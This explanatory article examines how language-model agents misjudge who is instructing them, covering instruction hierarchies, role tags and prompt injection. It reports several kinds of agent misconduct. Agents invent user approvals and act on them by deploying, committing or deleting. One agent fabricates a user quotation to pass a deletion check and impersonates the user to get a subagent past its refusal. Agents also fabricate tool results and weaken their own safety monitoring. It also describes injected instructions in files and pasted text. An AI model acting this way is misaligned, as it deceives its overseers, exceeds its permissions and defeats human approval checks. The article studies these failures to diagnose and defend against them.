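# Invented and mistaken authority in language-model agents

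## How does an agent know who is giving it instructions?

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account, to act over many steps. People use agents to write software, sort files, answer customers and book travel. An agent takes instructions from the company that trained the model, the business that deploys it, and the person typing the request. It also reads many web pages, emails and documents written by people who have no authority over it, and many of these contain instructions too.

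Agents sometimes act on a wrong belief about who issued an instruction or what authority they have. They act on an approval that nobody gave, attribute their own words to the user, or obey someone with no right to instruct them. "Command authority confusion" is a descriptive label for these errors, not an established technical term. Researchers mostly write about role confusion, instruction hierarchy failure and unauthorised action, which overlap with it and with one another.

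### One stream of tokens

A language model has only text from which to tell who is giving it instructions, while an office worker can tell a manager's request from a stranger's by the face, voice or email address. Software turns the model's input into a single sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) stresses that system instructions, user questions, earlier dialogue, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning all reach the model in this one sequence.

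The stream gets its only structure from the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, labels each message, runs its tools and asks for approvals. The harness marks each stretch of text with role tags: system, developer, user, assistant, reasoning or tool. According to Ye and colleagues, a tag indicates who is speaking, how the model should interpret the text and what it should generate next. A user tag marks outside text, possibly hostile, that needs a response. An assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output.

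Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the application always sets a message's role and the model generates the content. So a model cannot turn its own text into a user message, even if the text reads like one.

A tag records the channel through which text arrived, which is only a rough guide to who wrote it. OpenAI uses the user role for end users' messages, but also as "a catch-all" for other data meant for the model. Developers can send messages under the assistant role that the model never wrote. The model also can't know whether there is an end user separate from the developer. Even a model that read the tags perfectly would have some doubt about who was giving it instructions, and Ye and colleagues present evidence that models do not read them perfectly.

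### A short transcript

An accountancy firm might give its staff an agent to manage a shared drive. The input begins with a system message in which the firm's IT department tells the agent to help staff with their files, to delete nothing until the user has approved a list, and never to delete tax records. Maria, a bookkeeper, then asks in a user message which of last year's draft invoices are duplicates. The model reasons, in text the harness keeps under a separate role, that it needs to see the folder first and that the duplicates could probably be deleted afterwards, though Maria has asked only for a list. It then calls a tool to run a shell command that lists the folder and prints any text files inside. The harness runs the command and adds the output under a tool tag. The output contains forty file names and a note that Maria's colleague Tom left there in the spring, asking for the duplicates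 to be removed because they keep confusing people.

The system message should carry the most authority. Maria's request binds the agent as long as it stays within the IT department's rules. Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning tag as a signal to trust the text and act on its conclusions, so reasoning can directly influence the next step, but it cannot grant permission. If the model writes in its reasoning that the duplicates could probably go, Maria still hasn't approved deleting them. The tool call is also the model's output, so the authority for it has to come from elsewhere.

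The agent should treat the tool result as information, never as a command. Tom's note is a polite request, and he may well be right about the duplicates, but the agent should still treat the note as a fact about the folder, namely that somebody called Tom wanted these files removed.

Most tasks take more than one tool call. In OpenAI's format, the harness appends each tool result to the conversation and runs the model again until the model signals the end of its turn. This loop can run many times in a long task, so the two messages people wrote at the start become a small part of what the model reads. Those messages may even be removed. For example, OpenAI truncates ChatGPT conversations that exceed the model's capacity, keeping the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

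### Who outranks whom

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, distinguishes principals from people whose interests Claude should only take into account. For example, when Claude negotiates on someone's behalf, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not take their orders. An instruction hierarchy is a ranking that determines whose instruction the agent should follow when two conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish one and train their models to follow it.

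OpenAI set out six levels in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, from the top down:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec itself, which no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets, either in the Spec or through system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from those who build applications on OpenAI's models.
4. User: instructions from the end user.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can displace, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate displaces the default against swearing.
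6. No authority: the model's own messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message.

OpenAI and Anthropic use the word "system" differently. In OpenAI's scheme, only OpenAI writes system messages, so the accountancy firm's rules would go in a developer message. Anthropic's business customers typically put their rules in the system prompt.

To apply the ranking, the model first collects candidate instructions from the Spec and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. Each candidate has the authority level of the section or message that contains it. The model then discards any candidate that conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher one, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any that looks like a mistake. It leaves out text with no authority unless an applicable instruction delegates authority to that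 text. For example, if Maria told the agent to do whatever Tom's note asks, Tom's request would have her authority, still subject to the IT department's rules.

A ranking of this kind leaves users a good deal of freedom. OpenAI explains that a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the request outranks a lower-level default against abuse, but that a user's request can't override the hard rule against helping with a bomb.

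OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The ranking, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, now falls under that value, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

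The order of authority seems to have stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. OpenAI had also issued a version on 18 August, but the additions listed in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) concern teenagers and the model's capabilities and limits.

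Two of the October changes concern authority. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. OpenAI also tells the model, in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, that its guess about what a user will eventually choose does not count as a choice the user has made. This comes close to a rule against invented approvals. However, as Infobae notes, OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the document.

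Anthropic's ranking is looser. *Claude's Constitution*, the web edition of the company's current January 2026 constitution, names the same three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users. Askell and colleagues want Claude to trust them in roughly that order, but add that this is "not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove. An operator who asks for clearly harmful behaviour loses trust, and Claude may refuse Anthropic if it asks for something wrong. Operators can give a user as much trust as they have themselves, but no more.

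Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. An Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt, for example, is acting as an operator. Claude should assume by default that Anthropic is not taking part in the conversation, and it should distrust unverified messages that claim to come from the company. If text in the user's turn claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should be wary of giving it more than user-level trust. Claude can be less wary when the text asks for more caution. If the supposed operator tells Claude not to curse, Claude can comply, because it would do the same for a user.

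Askell and colleagues class everyone and everything else as non-principals. These include other people in the conversation, other AI agents, and "conversational inputs" such as tool results, documents, and search results. Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but follow its principals' guidance on what to do.

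The same logic applies to subagents, which are model instances that an agent starts and instructs. The agent in charge acts as their operator or user. Whatever they send back to it is conversational input, which counts as information rather than commands.

The two companies agree about Tom's note, since both deny authority to a file that turns up in a tool result. They differ on conflicts between principals. OpenAI's model follows a fairly mechanical rule for sorting them, while Claude has to weigh trust against harm and context. Anthropic's approach should cope better with an abusive operator, but it makes errors harder to diagnose, because a departure from the usual order may be either a mistake about authority or the judgement that Anthropic asked for.

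### Three errors in the same transcript

If the agent in the shared drive example deletes twelve invoices, its action is wrong under either company's ranking, because Maria asked for a list and never approved a deletion. The agent could have deleted them for quite different reasons.

After listing the folder, the agent might have written that Maria had confirmed the deletion, even though the stream contains no such message. This is an invented command, which is an instruction or approval that the agent attributes to a principal although no principal sent it.

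The agent might instead have reported that Maria asked for the duplicates to be removed, when the request came from Tom, in a text file that arrived under a tool tag. This is source misattribution, which means crediting text in the input to the wrong source. The agent can also misattribute its own words. Its reasoning included the thought that the duplicates could probably be removed, and a few steps later it may attribute that thought to Maria.

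In the last route, the agent knows who is speaking but misjudges that person's authority. It correctly notes that Tom left the request in a file, then deletes the invoices because Tom works at the firm and so presumably has a say. The agent can make the same mistake with a genuine principal. If Maria, a user, asked it to delete last year's tax records and it took her word as enough to lift the IT department's ban, it would be wrongly ranking a user above the IT department.

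All of these errors can happen without an attacker. Tom meant no harm, and the model invented the confirmation on its own. But attackers can deliberately cause the misattribution and the misjudged authority, usually through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent should treat only as data, such as a web page, an email or a file. The attack succeeds when the agent carries out those instructions as if they came from someone entitled to give them. If an outsider had planted the note in Maria's folder, the agent would have made the same mistake, but as the result of an attack.

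Ye and colleagues use the term a little more broadly, for any attack in which low-privilege content gains the authority of a higher-privilege role, including when a user imitates a system prompt to get around a policy.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec put being misled by a third party under misaligned goals, along with misunderstanding the user. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 edition lists third-party manipulation separately from failures that originate with the model. The two can still be hard to tell apart in practice. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summary. A postscript in the pasted text asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN", the abbreviation for a US social security number, and forward any matches to a stranger. The message is correctly tagged as the user's, but the user may never have read the postscript.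 OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the postscript and ask whether the user meant it.

The researchers' terms don't match these errors one to one. Role confusion, as Ye and colleagues define it, happens when untrusted text imitates a role and gains that role's authority, so it is mostly a theory of misattribution. An instruction hierarchy failure happens whenever a model follows a lower-ranked instruction over a higher-ranked one, whatever the reason. Unauthorised action is broader still and includes cases where the agent isn't confused about authority. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. The command was real and came from the right person, but the assistant misread what it meant.

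An observer who sees only the missing invoices cannot tell which error occurred. The log is enough to identify an invented command, because a search for Maria's approval finds nothing. Misattribution and misjudged authority are harder to distinguish. Ye and colleagues point out this difficulty in earlier experiments that moved an instruction from one role to another and found that the model's output often stayed the same. The model could have produced that result by misperceiving the role, or by perceiving it correctly and ignoring the ranking.

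## Do agents invent messages from their users?

In 2026 users of coding agents began to report that an agent had answered its own question as if it were the user and then acted on the answer. No attacker was involved in these cases. Most of them come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which works in a terminal and can edit files and run commands on the user's machine. The evidence is mostly public posts, many with screenshots, plus one case that Anthropic found in its own monitoring.

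### The reported cases

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) reported two cases from late January. Gareth Dwyer, a programmer, had let Claude Code and a few other agents work without permission prompts since about June 2025, on his own computer and on some unimportant servers. They had scared him twice with ordinary task mistakes, deleting a backup file before using it and deploying to the wrong project, but he had quickly undone the damage. On 27 January, however, he noticed an agent giving itself instructions and taking them to be his.

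Dwyer had asked Claude Code to run a local preview of an article he was writing and to name the five worst typos or errors. It correctly found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." Dwyer had not asked it to publish the article, but it used its deployment skill, a stored procedure for publishing a site, to put the uncorrected draft online. When he asked whether it had really just done that, it attributed the invented message to him, answering, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the errors and published the article again.

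In Dwyer's other case, the agent had failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes or whether the results were enough. It then answered as if it were Dwyer, saying that the results were enough, adding thanks, and remarking that the Amsterdam–Johannesburg price of $875 looked like the best deal. For the routes still missing, it wrote "I'll check Skyscanner manually," making up a plan for Dwyer that gave it a reason to stop work.

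*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added examples from other people in April. One Reddit user posted a session in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to shut down a machine with an expensive AI processor, and then claimed the user had given it. Another user, nathell, shared a transcript in which the agent asked "Shall I commit this progress?" (record the changes in the project's history) and treated its own question as the user's approval. Many readers had told Dwyer and the Reddit user to give their agents less access. Dwyer thinks this misses the point. After months of use, he had a feel for the mistakes an agent makes and how closely to watch it, and he regards confusion over who said what as a different class of bug from hallucination or missing permission boundaries.

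The same month, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (Young, 2026) described the error in unattended sessions. Edward James Young and another user had left Claude Code in a loop to monitor training runs, the long computations that produce a machine-learning model. Between checks, it wrote itself unprompted messages that began with "Human:" and acted on them. Some contained requests to change how it monitored the runs, and it did so. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7.

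A commenter on Young's post had run into the problem with Opus 4.6 in late March. The agent had asked whether to commit its work and update CLAUDE.md, the file that holds its standing instructions for a project. A notice then appeared that a background agent had finished an experiment. The words "Yes, please commit" appeared directly below it, along with a request to change one of the project's default settings from then on. The agent had read one file by the time the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed the message. The agent immediately agreed that the message had looked like the user's but wasn't, and said that it would disregard it and had changed nothing.

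When challenged, one agent blamed the user and the other conceded, but the two users had challenged them differently. Dwyer asked the agent what it had done, while the commenter told the other agent that the message wasn't theirs, and a model can simply accept that kind of correction. Neither answer is good evidence of how the message reached the model.

In May the error appeared in Cursor, a code editor with its own agent and harness. A user described a session with Opus 4.7 in a post on the company's forum, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026). The agent had stopped and offered options A, B and C. A block of text then appeared with the word "Human:", the date and time, the tags Cursor puts around a user's query, and the Chinese for "I choose B". The user had sent nothing, but the agent responded as if they had chosen B. Other messages the user had not written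 followed, including "[Stop]" and a repeated request to continue an interrupted response. The user's account page showed several costly model requests within a few minutes.

Anthropic found a related case while monitoring internal use of Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests before release, describes an agent that was tracking how many alerts in a row had gone without a human response. The agent claimed that a user had told it "well done Claude!", made up a name for this user, and reset the counter, even though nobody had replied.

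In the shared drive example, inventing Maria's approval and crediting her with somebody else's words were separate errors. In most of these cases, they occur together. The agent writes an approval that nobody gave, then reads its own words as the user's. In nathell's case, the agent credited a question to the wrong speaker but didn't invent a reply. An invented approval in the transcript also makes the log harder to use. A search of Dwyer's session finds a sentence that reads exactly like permission, and only a record of where it came from can show that it wasn't.

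### Model or harness?

People have offered three explanations, which predict different things about the log and about what would make the error rarer.

| Explanation | Role tag on the invented message | What should change the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabels a message | User | Repairing the harness, whichever model it runs |
| The model writes user-style text inside its own turn and later reads it as the user's | Assistant or reasoning | Changing the model, or making user messages harder to imitate |
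| Training leaves the model able and inclined to continue the user's side | Assistant or reasoning | Retraining; until then the error should follow the model from one harness to another |

A training problem would explain why a model writes the user's part at all, so it and the explanation in the row above could both be true. A harness fault could add to either.

Dwyer at first blamed the harness, the software surrounding the model. He thought it was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why Claude attributed them to him so confidently. If so, the model was correctly treating text under a user tag as the user's, and the fault lay entirely in the harness.

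A harness error of this sort probably caused a milder complaint from users of an earlier model, Claude 3.7. The search company Kagi offers an assistant that searches the web and passes the results to a model. One user found that in later replies the model insisted that the user was "showing" it this material, as if they were uploading the same files with every message. The results were real, but the model attributed them to the user. The user also recalled that the problem had occurred before, gone away and come back, which fits changes in how the assistant packaged its search results better than a fixed trait of the model.

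Anthropic has corrected a more serious error in Claude Code. Until version 2.1.183, the harness treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages that one program sends another when something happens) as keyboard input, so a timer could in principle have approved an action that was waiting for a person. Anthropic now labels these messages as task notifications, which can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, where automatic checks replace most requests for the user's permission. The harness alone caused this command authority confusion, so improving the model would not have fixed it.

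The harness may also have had too few labels to choose from. In June 2026, Syraxius proposed a fix to vLLM, a program for running language models, in *Normalize Claude Code system messages*. Newer builds of Claude Code had begun to send system messages mid-conversation, where vLLM accepted only the user and assistant roles, so vLLM rejected the requests. If older builds of Claude Code kept to those two roles, the harness had to send its own notices under one of them. After a model has read twenty automatic notices tagged as the user's, the user tag is weak evidence that a person is present.

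The timing gives the harness explanation some further support. Dwyer saw the error a few times in one day and then not again for months. Developers can change a harness overnight, while released models usually change less often, so a faulty harness update would produce a cluster like this. But Dwyer could not decide between a recurring fault and coincidence, and a handful of sightings by one person can easily cluster by chance.

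But mislabelling alone cannot account for the content of the messages. If the harness had tagged the model's reasoning as a user message, the text should still read like reasoning, with remarks about the task and what to try next. "That's enough, thanks!" and the promise to check Skyscanner by hand do not. Something other than a user composed them as a user's replies. A harness might still have misdirected a message that a model wrote for another purpose. Agents write instructions to their subagents, and Dwyer suspected that Claude Code had begun to use subagents more often and less well. An order to deploy could have started as an instruction to a subagent and ended up in the wrong conversation. This explanation fits the Skyscanner message less well, because an agent would have little apparent reason to tell a subagent that it planned to look up flights itself.

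### Text written in the wrong voice

A model normally ends its turn with a special marker, and the harness then stops it and waits for the user. The markers that open a user's turn usually stop the model too. But if the model imitates the user's next message in ordinary words, without either marker, nothing stops it. The imitation becomes part of the model's own turn, and the model continues from it. After "Please deploy", a call to the deployment tool is a natural continuation. When the harness sends the conversation back for the next step, the sentence appears under the assistant tag. The model then has to rely on that tag to recognize that the user didn't write the sentence, even though it reads like a user's message. Ye and colleagues found that models are often poor at this, for reasons covered in a later section.

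The commenter's transcript fits this account well. Claude Code marks lines typed by the user with one symbol and lines from the agent with another. "Yes, please commit" appeared with the agent's symbol, and the user's protest a moment later appeared with the user's. So the harness did not display the approval as typed input, though the input sent to the model could have differed from the display.

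In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a member of Cursor's staff attributed the incident to two known bugs. The staff had more evidence than in most cases because the user had supplied the identifier of the faulty request. One bug was in the editor, which added a request to continue an interrupted response even when the response was complete, so the model carried on. The other involved the model, which repeated the structural tags of its prompt in its own output. Cursor had not escaped those tags (altered them to count as plain text), so they could be mistaken for a real message. Together the two bugs produced the costly loop.

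Some months later, Cursor's staff wrote that newer versions had made the false requests to continue much less common, but that the fake "Human:" blocks were still under investigation. This helps to separate the causes, though it isn't a controlled test and Cursor published no counts. If the faulty requests had caused the invented choices, the repair should have reduced both, and the staff would presumably have reported that.

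The problem recurred in Cursor, which is further evidence against any explanation that depends on one fault in Claude Code. The two companies wrote their harnesses separately, but both the forum user and Young were running Opus 4.7. Young's messages also began with "Human:", like the block in Cursor. The timestamp and query tags around the invented choice show that the model can also copy the format of the harness it is working in.

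Anthropic's second change to Claude Code also suggests that the false approvals came from the model rather than the harness. Since version 2.1.205, notifications from background tasks have stated explicitly that no human input has occurred. Anthropic said this was to prevent agents from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". If the harness had been recording these approvals as typed input, Anthropic could have corrected the label directly, as it did in version 2.1.183, instead of adding a statement for the model to read. Apparently the company had seen agents write an approval into the transcript after a notification and then rely on it, as in the commenter's transcript. In Young's monitoring loops and the case of the invented praise, the agent was also dealing with automatic events while no person was talking to it.

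Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.183* (2026) dates the earlier of these releases to 18 June, and its *Claude Code 2.1.205* (2026) dates the later one to 8 July, so both came after all the user reports above. Anthropic's release notes don't link either change to a particular report or give figures on how well the changes worked.

Models sometimes invent text when the harness returns an empty result. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent guide by the maintainer of a set of safety add-ons, collects user reports of this. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once, and when one fails it may cancel the others, leaving some results empty. According to the reports, Opus 4.8 then sometimes writes the expected output itself, and in one report it also made up an instruction from the user. Users found that the fabrication stopped or became far rarer when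 they went back to Opus 4.7 in the same harness, which suggests that the model matters as well as the software. The guide is second-hand, its author also sells a handbook on the problem, and the users didn't run controlled comparisons. Opus 4.7 also invented messages for Young and in Cursor, so switching to it can't fully solve the problem.

Dwyer also mentions that the error seems to occur when a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in. This pattern is useful to anyone trying to reproduce the error, but it fits both explanations equally well. The model could be losing track of the tags in a very long input, or the harness could be losing or changing a label when it starts to shorten or summarise the history, which happens at the same point.

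### Why a model would continue the user's side

A language model first learns to predict whatever text comes next, including both sides of a conversation. Later training teaches it to write only the assistant's part and then stop. A commenter on Young's post points out that a model without this later training will often carry on as the user if the tags are missing, because the user's words were the last thing it saw. Every chat model therefore starts out able to write a user's reply, but this doesn't explain why a finished model would do so with the tags in place.

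The invented messages appeared where a user would normally speak next, which may help explain them. Dwyer's agent had just asked whether to repeat the flight search, the commenter's had asked whether to commit, the one in Cursor had offered a menu, and the list of typos also invited a decision. The most predictable continuation at such a point is the user's answer, so a model that fails to end its turn there is likely to write that answer. Random corruption of the tags ought to produce invented messages in the middle of explanations and tool calls as well. Perhaps it does, and people overlook them because they have no consequences.

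Training on a particular harness might strengthen the habit. In July 2026, the programmer Ronacher wrote about a different problem, faulty tool calls by Opus 4.8. He suspects that Anthropic now trains its models inside Claude Code or something very similar, where they would learn what counts as success and which mistakes are tolerated. If so, a model could also learn the usual sequence of question, approval and action so well that it writes the user's approval itself. This is only an analogy, since Ronacher's hypothesis concerns the format of tool calls, and he offers it as his strongest guess.

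Another commenter raised the more worrying possibility that agents invent permission because it is convenient. An agent inclined to skip a difficult test faces a conflict between its instructions and the easy way to finish, and imagining a user who says that skipping the test is fine removes the conflict. Several of the invented messages were convenient, allowing the agent to publish, commit its work or abandon a search that had gone badly. However, real users also tend to say yes when an agent asks whether to go ahead, so a model that only predicted the most likely reply would produce convenient messages too. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to look at situations where the likely reply is inconvenient, such as an order to start a long task again. If invented users rarely gave such orders while real users often did, convenience would be the better explanation. The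 question is more pressing when an agent makes up a quotation to satisfy a check that requires the user's approval, as Fable 5.1 did in a case discussed in the next section.

On present evidence, the model probably wrote the invented text itself in most of these cases. The wording, the display in the commenter's transcript, the Cursor diagnosis and the recurrence in a second harness all support this. Harness faults also occur and can produce a false approval on their own, and ambiguous notices and unescaped tags probably make the model's error more likely. The case for a specific fault in training is much weaker, since it is based on where the messages occur and on an analogy.

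### The logs that would decide it

To determine who wrote a suspect message, an investigator would need the model's raw output and the exact inputs sent to the model just before and just after the message appeared, with the role tag on every stretch of text. Screenshots aren't enough, because they show only what the harness displayed to a person. If the message first appears in the input under a user tag, and no model output contains it, the harness or something connected to it put it there. If the message appears in the model's raw output, the model wrote it, and the next input shows whether the harness tagged it correctly.

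The raw output has to include the reasoning and the reason the model stopped. These would show whether the agent's question and the user's supposed answer came from a single output, or whether some event restarted the model in between. A separate record of keystrokes, timers, background notices and subagent messages would identify the event. Users can't see some of this evidence. The harness sends a structured request, and the developer's servers convert it into the final sequence of tokens, so only Anthropic could see a fault in the conversion.

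The reasoning is particularly easy to lose. According to a post published alongside Young's, many systems delete a model's reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrives, and rough tests suggested that Claude Code does too. An agent that reasoned its way to an imaginary approval may then have no record of that reasoning when the user asks about it. It can see the action and perhaps the sentence, and has to guess at the rest. Anthropic has also described a Claude Code bug that continuously dropped the model's earlier reasoning, so the model kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its course. Human reviews, automated reviews and tests all missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic linked it to forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, and did not mention invented messages. But the bug shows how much a harness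 can change what the model sees without any sign on the user's screen.

With the logs, an investigator could replay the same input a few hundred times and count how often the model invents a message from the user. They could then vary the tag on the last notice, the length of the history, the model or the harness, one at a time. Ronacher's work on faulty tool calls shows that this is feasible. He could reproduce the fault only with another user's transcripts. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the earlier reasoning halved the rate, and a stricter setting for tool calls eliminated the failures. A similar experiment on Dwyer's typo session or nathell's transcript would be more useful for finding the cause than collecting another hundred screenshots.

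### How often it happens

Public reports can't show how often agents invent messages from their users, because they cover only the errors that people noticed and chose to post, out of an unknown number of sessions. Dwyer's April article reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and drew further examples, from which he concluded that the problem was widespread. But a problem can affect many people and still be rare in any one person's work. Dwyer also suspects that people notice invented messages only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If he is right, an invented "thanks" at the end of a finished task would probably go unnoticed.

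Anthropic's monitoring provides the only published figure related to this question. Anthropic's card includes the invented praise in a group of "somewhat harmless but erratic behaviors" found in less than 0.001% of Fable 5.1's completions. The group also includes several web addresses with the wrong ending and an odd command to delete a standard system file, so invented messages account for only part of the figure. A completion is a single response from the model, and one long task can take hundreds. At a rate of 0.001%, a task of 500 completions would have about a 0.5% chance of containing at least one of these behaviours. The figure also depends on an automated monitor recognising the behaviour, and it covers Anthropic's internal traffic, which may differ considerably from a customer's.

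Anthropic also tests its models for what it calls input hallucination, making up or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. This would include an invented approval from the user, but also an invented line in a spreadsheet. In an automated audit, one model probes the model under test in about 4,100 sessions, using some 2,100 scenarios, and another model scores the behaviour on a scale with a maximum of 10. The scenarios are deliberately unusual, and the judge scores nearly every session on every measure, including sessions where the problem could hardly arise. Anthropic therefore regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, and users can't infer from them how often to expect the error.

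Recent models are improving by this measure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, hallucinates inputs "significantly less than previous models", including Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. When it released Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model hallucinated markedly less in general than Sonnet 4.6. However, the meaning of the measure has varied. In the tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it covered claiming to have tools that nobody had provided and making up the content of missing inputs, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary. Anthropic has also since released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* as moderately more capable, so the 5.1 results are for its previous model.

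The audit is weakest in the conditions where users have reported the problem. Anthropic acknowledges limited coverage of very long sessions and of work involving several agents, and notes that condensing a long history can change how a model behaves. Young's loops, the finished background agent in the commenter's transcript and Dwyer's suspicion about nearly full conversations all involve these conditions. A model could therefore do much better on the audit and still invent messages from its user during a long unattended job.

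Nobody knows whether Claude makes this error more often than other models do. All the detailed cases involve Claude models, but that could be largely because Claude Code users post about their tools. Dwyer mentions that people have reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including on ChatGPT's website, but he gives no examples. If other developers' models made the error just as often under the same conditions, a flaw peculiar to Anthropic's training would become an unlikely cause, and the general difficulty of marking speakers in a single stream of text would become a more likely one.

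## When an agent cites a permission nobody gave, is it mistaken or misleading?

In most of the users' reports, an agent wrote an approval into its own conversation and then acted on it. Anthropic has also caught agents presenting an invented permission when asked for one, in one case by an automated check and in the other by another agent. These cases look more like lying, because the agent claimed permission exactly when it needed the user's consent to continue. But an agent that sincerely believed it had permission would also cite it when asked, so the claim alone doesn't show whether the agent was lying or mistaken.

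### Two invented permissions

Anthropic found both cases while monitoring its internal use of Claude Fable 5.1, which includes test runs as well as ordinary work. In one, the agent needed more computing capacity for an experiment and could free some by deleting another job. A check required the user's explicit approval for the deletion. The agent gave the check a quotation that it attributed to the user but that the user had never written. It began "Bypass limit for deletes please" and asked for care in deleting the right things. The quotation satisfied the check, and Anthropic does not report that any other safeguard blocked the deletion.

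In the other case, the user had told the agent to "post" a review of a proposed code change. A subagent declined to post it without a direct order from the user, so the agent started a new subagent and wrote to it in the user's name. The agent claimed that the user had personally written the review and its six comments, wanted them posted under their own identity, and did not want to be asked again. The user had written neither the review nor the comments. Auto mode blocked the command.

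Anthropic places both cases in a group where the agent worked around safety classifiers (automatic filters on what it may do) that it seemed to regard as unfair, sometimes by exaggerating what the user wanted. The group made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions and included behaviour that involved no claim about the user, so invented permissions alone must be rarer. However, most completions give an agent no reason to claim permission. Someone deciding whether to accept an agent's word at a checkpoint would want to know how often agents invent permission when a check stops them, and that rate could be far higher than 0.01%.

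According to Anthropic, the agents in these cases were trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. Its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. Anthropic's account of the agents' goals is reasonable in both cases, since the user did want the review posted and the experiment did need the capacity. But an agent's goal doesn't settle whether it knew its claim was false. An employee who forges a manager's signature to get an order out on time is working for the company but still misleading the clerk who checks signatures.

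### What the agent might have believed

Suppose the accountancy firm's shared drive requires Maria's approval before it deletes a file, and the agent replies that she has given it. The agent may have a false memory of her approval, in the sense that it treats the approval as part of the conversation when no such message exists. One of the spontaneous user messages described earlier could cause this, as could a summary of a long conversation that recorded the agent's own suggestion as Maria's decision.

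Or the agent may have stretched a real instruction. If Maria had asked it to "sort out the duplicates", it might report that she had approved deleting them. People who delegate work rarely list every step, so an agent has to infer some permissions to be useful, but it is hard to know how much to infer. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring.

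The remaining possibility is that the agent knows Maria hasn't approved the deletion but says she has, because the drive won't proceed otherwise.

Each of these needs a different fix. Clearer labels and better summaries should reduce false memories, but would do little about an agent that knows the approval is missing. An agent that stretches instructions needs a better sense of when to ask. If agents knowingly misrepresent permission, the developer has to train them to be honest. Meanwhile, no check should depend on the agent's account of what the user said, a problem discussed in the later section on approval systems.

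The most direct test would be to replay the transcript up to the moment before the claim, in a separate copy of the conversation, and ask the agent whether the user has approved this action. An agent with a false memory should say yes and point to a message that isn't there. An agent that stretched an instruction should cite the real instruction and explain how it covers the action. If the agent says no but still claims approval when the original conversation continues, it had the correct information available and asserted the opposite. The question has to be neutral and come before the claim because, as the users' reports showed, an agent that has already been accused may simply agree.

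This test isn't perfect, because the question itself could make the agent review the conversation more carefully than it otherwise would. Researchers could partly correct for this by also removing the check that demands approval. An agent that invents approval to satisfy the check would then have no reason to do so, while a false memory should still sometimes appear.

### What the written reasoning can settle

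Part of Fable 5.1's reasoning in the subagent case survives. The agent noted that the first subagent had refused because "a peer's message isn't consent", and expected that a new subagent might treat the instruction as the user's own. So it understood why consent was missing and what would make it seem present. It can't have confused itself with the user by accident, as the agents in the previous section seem to have.

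The agent may still have believed that it had permission to post the review, and misrepresented only who was conveying that permission. The user had said "post", so the agent could reasonably believe this, and also believe that the subagent was being too strict about how the permission reached it. An assistant who has a manager's spoken agreement and signs the manager's name on the form is in much the same position.

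That defence doesn't cover the rest of the message. The word "post" doesn't imply that the user wrote the review or had ruled out further questions. These details made the request more convincing but no more accurate. The agent could honestly have passed on the user's exact word, said who had written the comments, and gone back to the user if the subagent still declined. In the subagent case, the agent therefore seems to have stretched its reading of what the user wanted and knowingly misrepresented who was speaking. It probably also knew that the authorship claim was false, although the published reasoning doesn't mention that claim.

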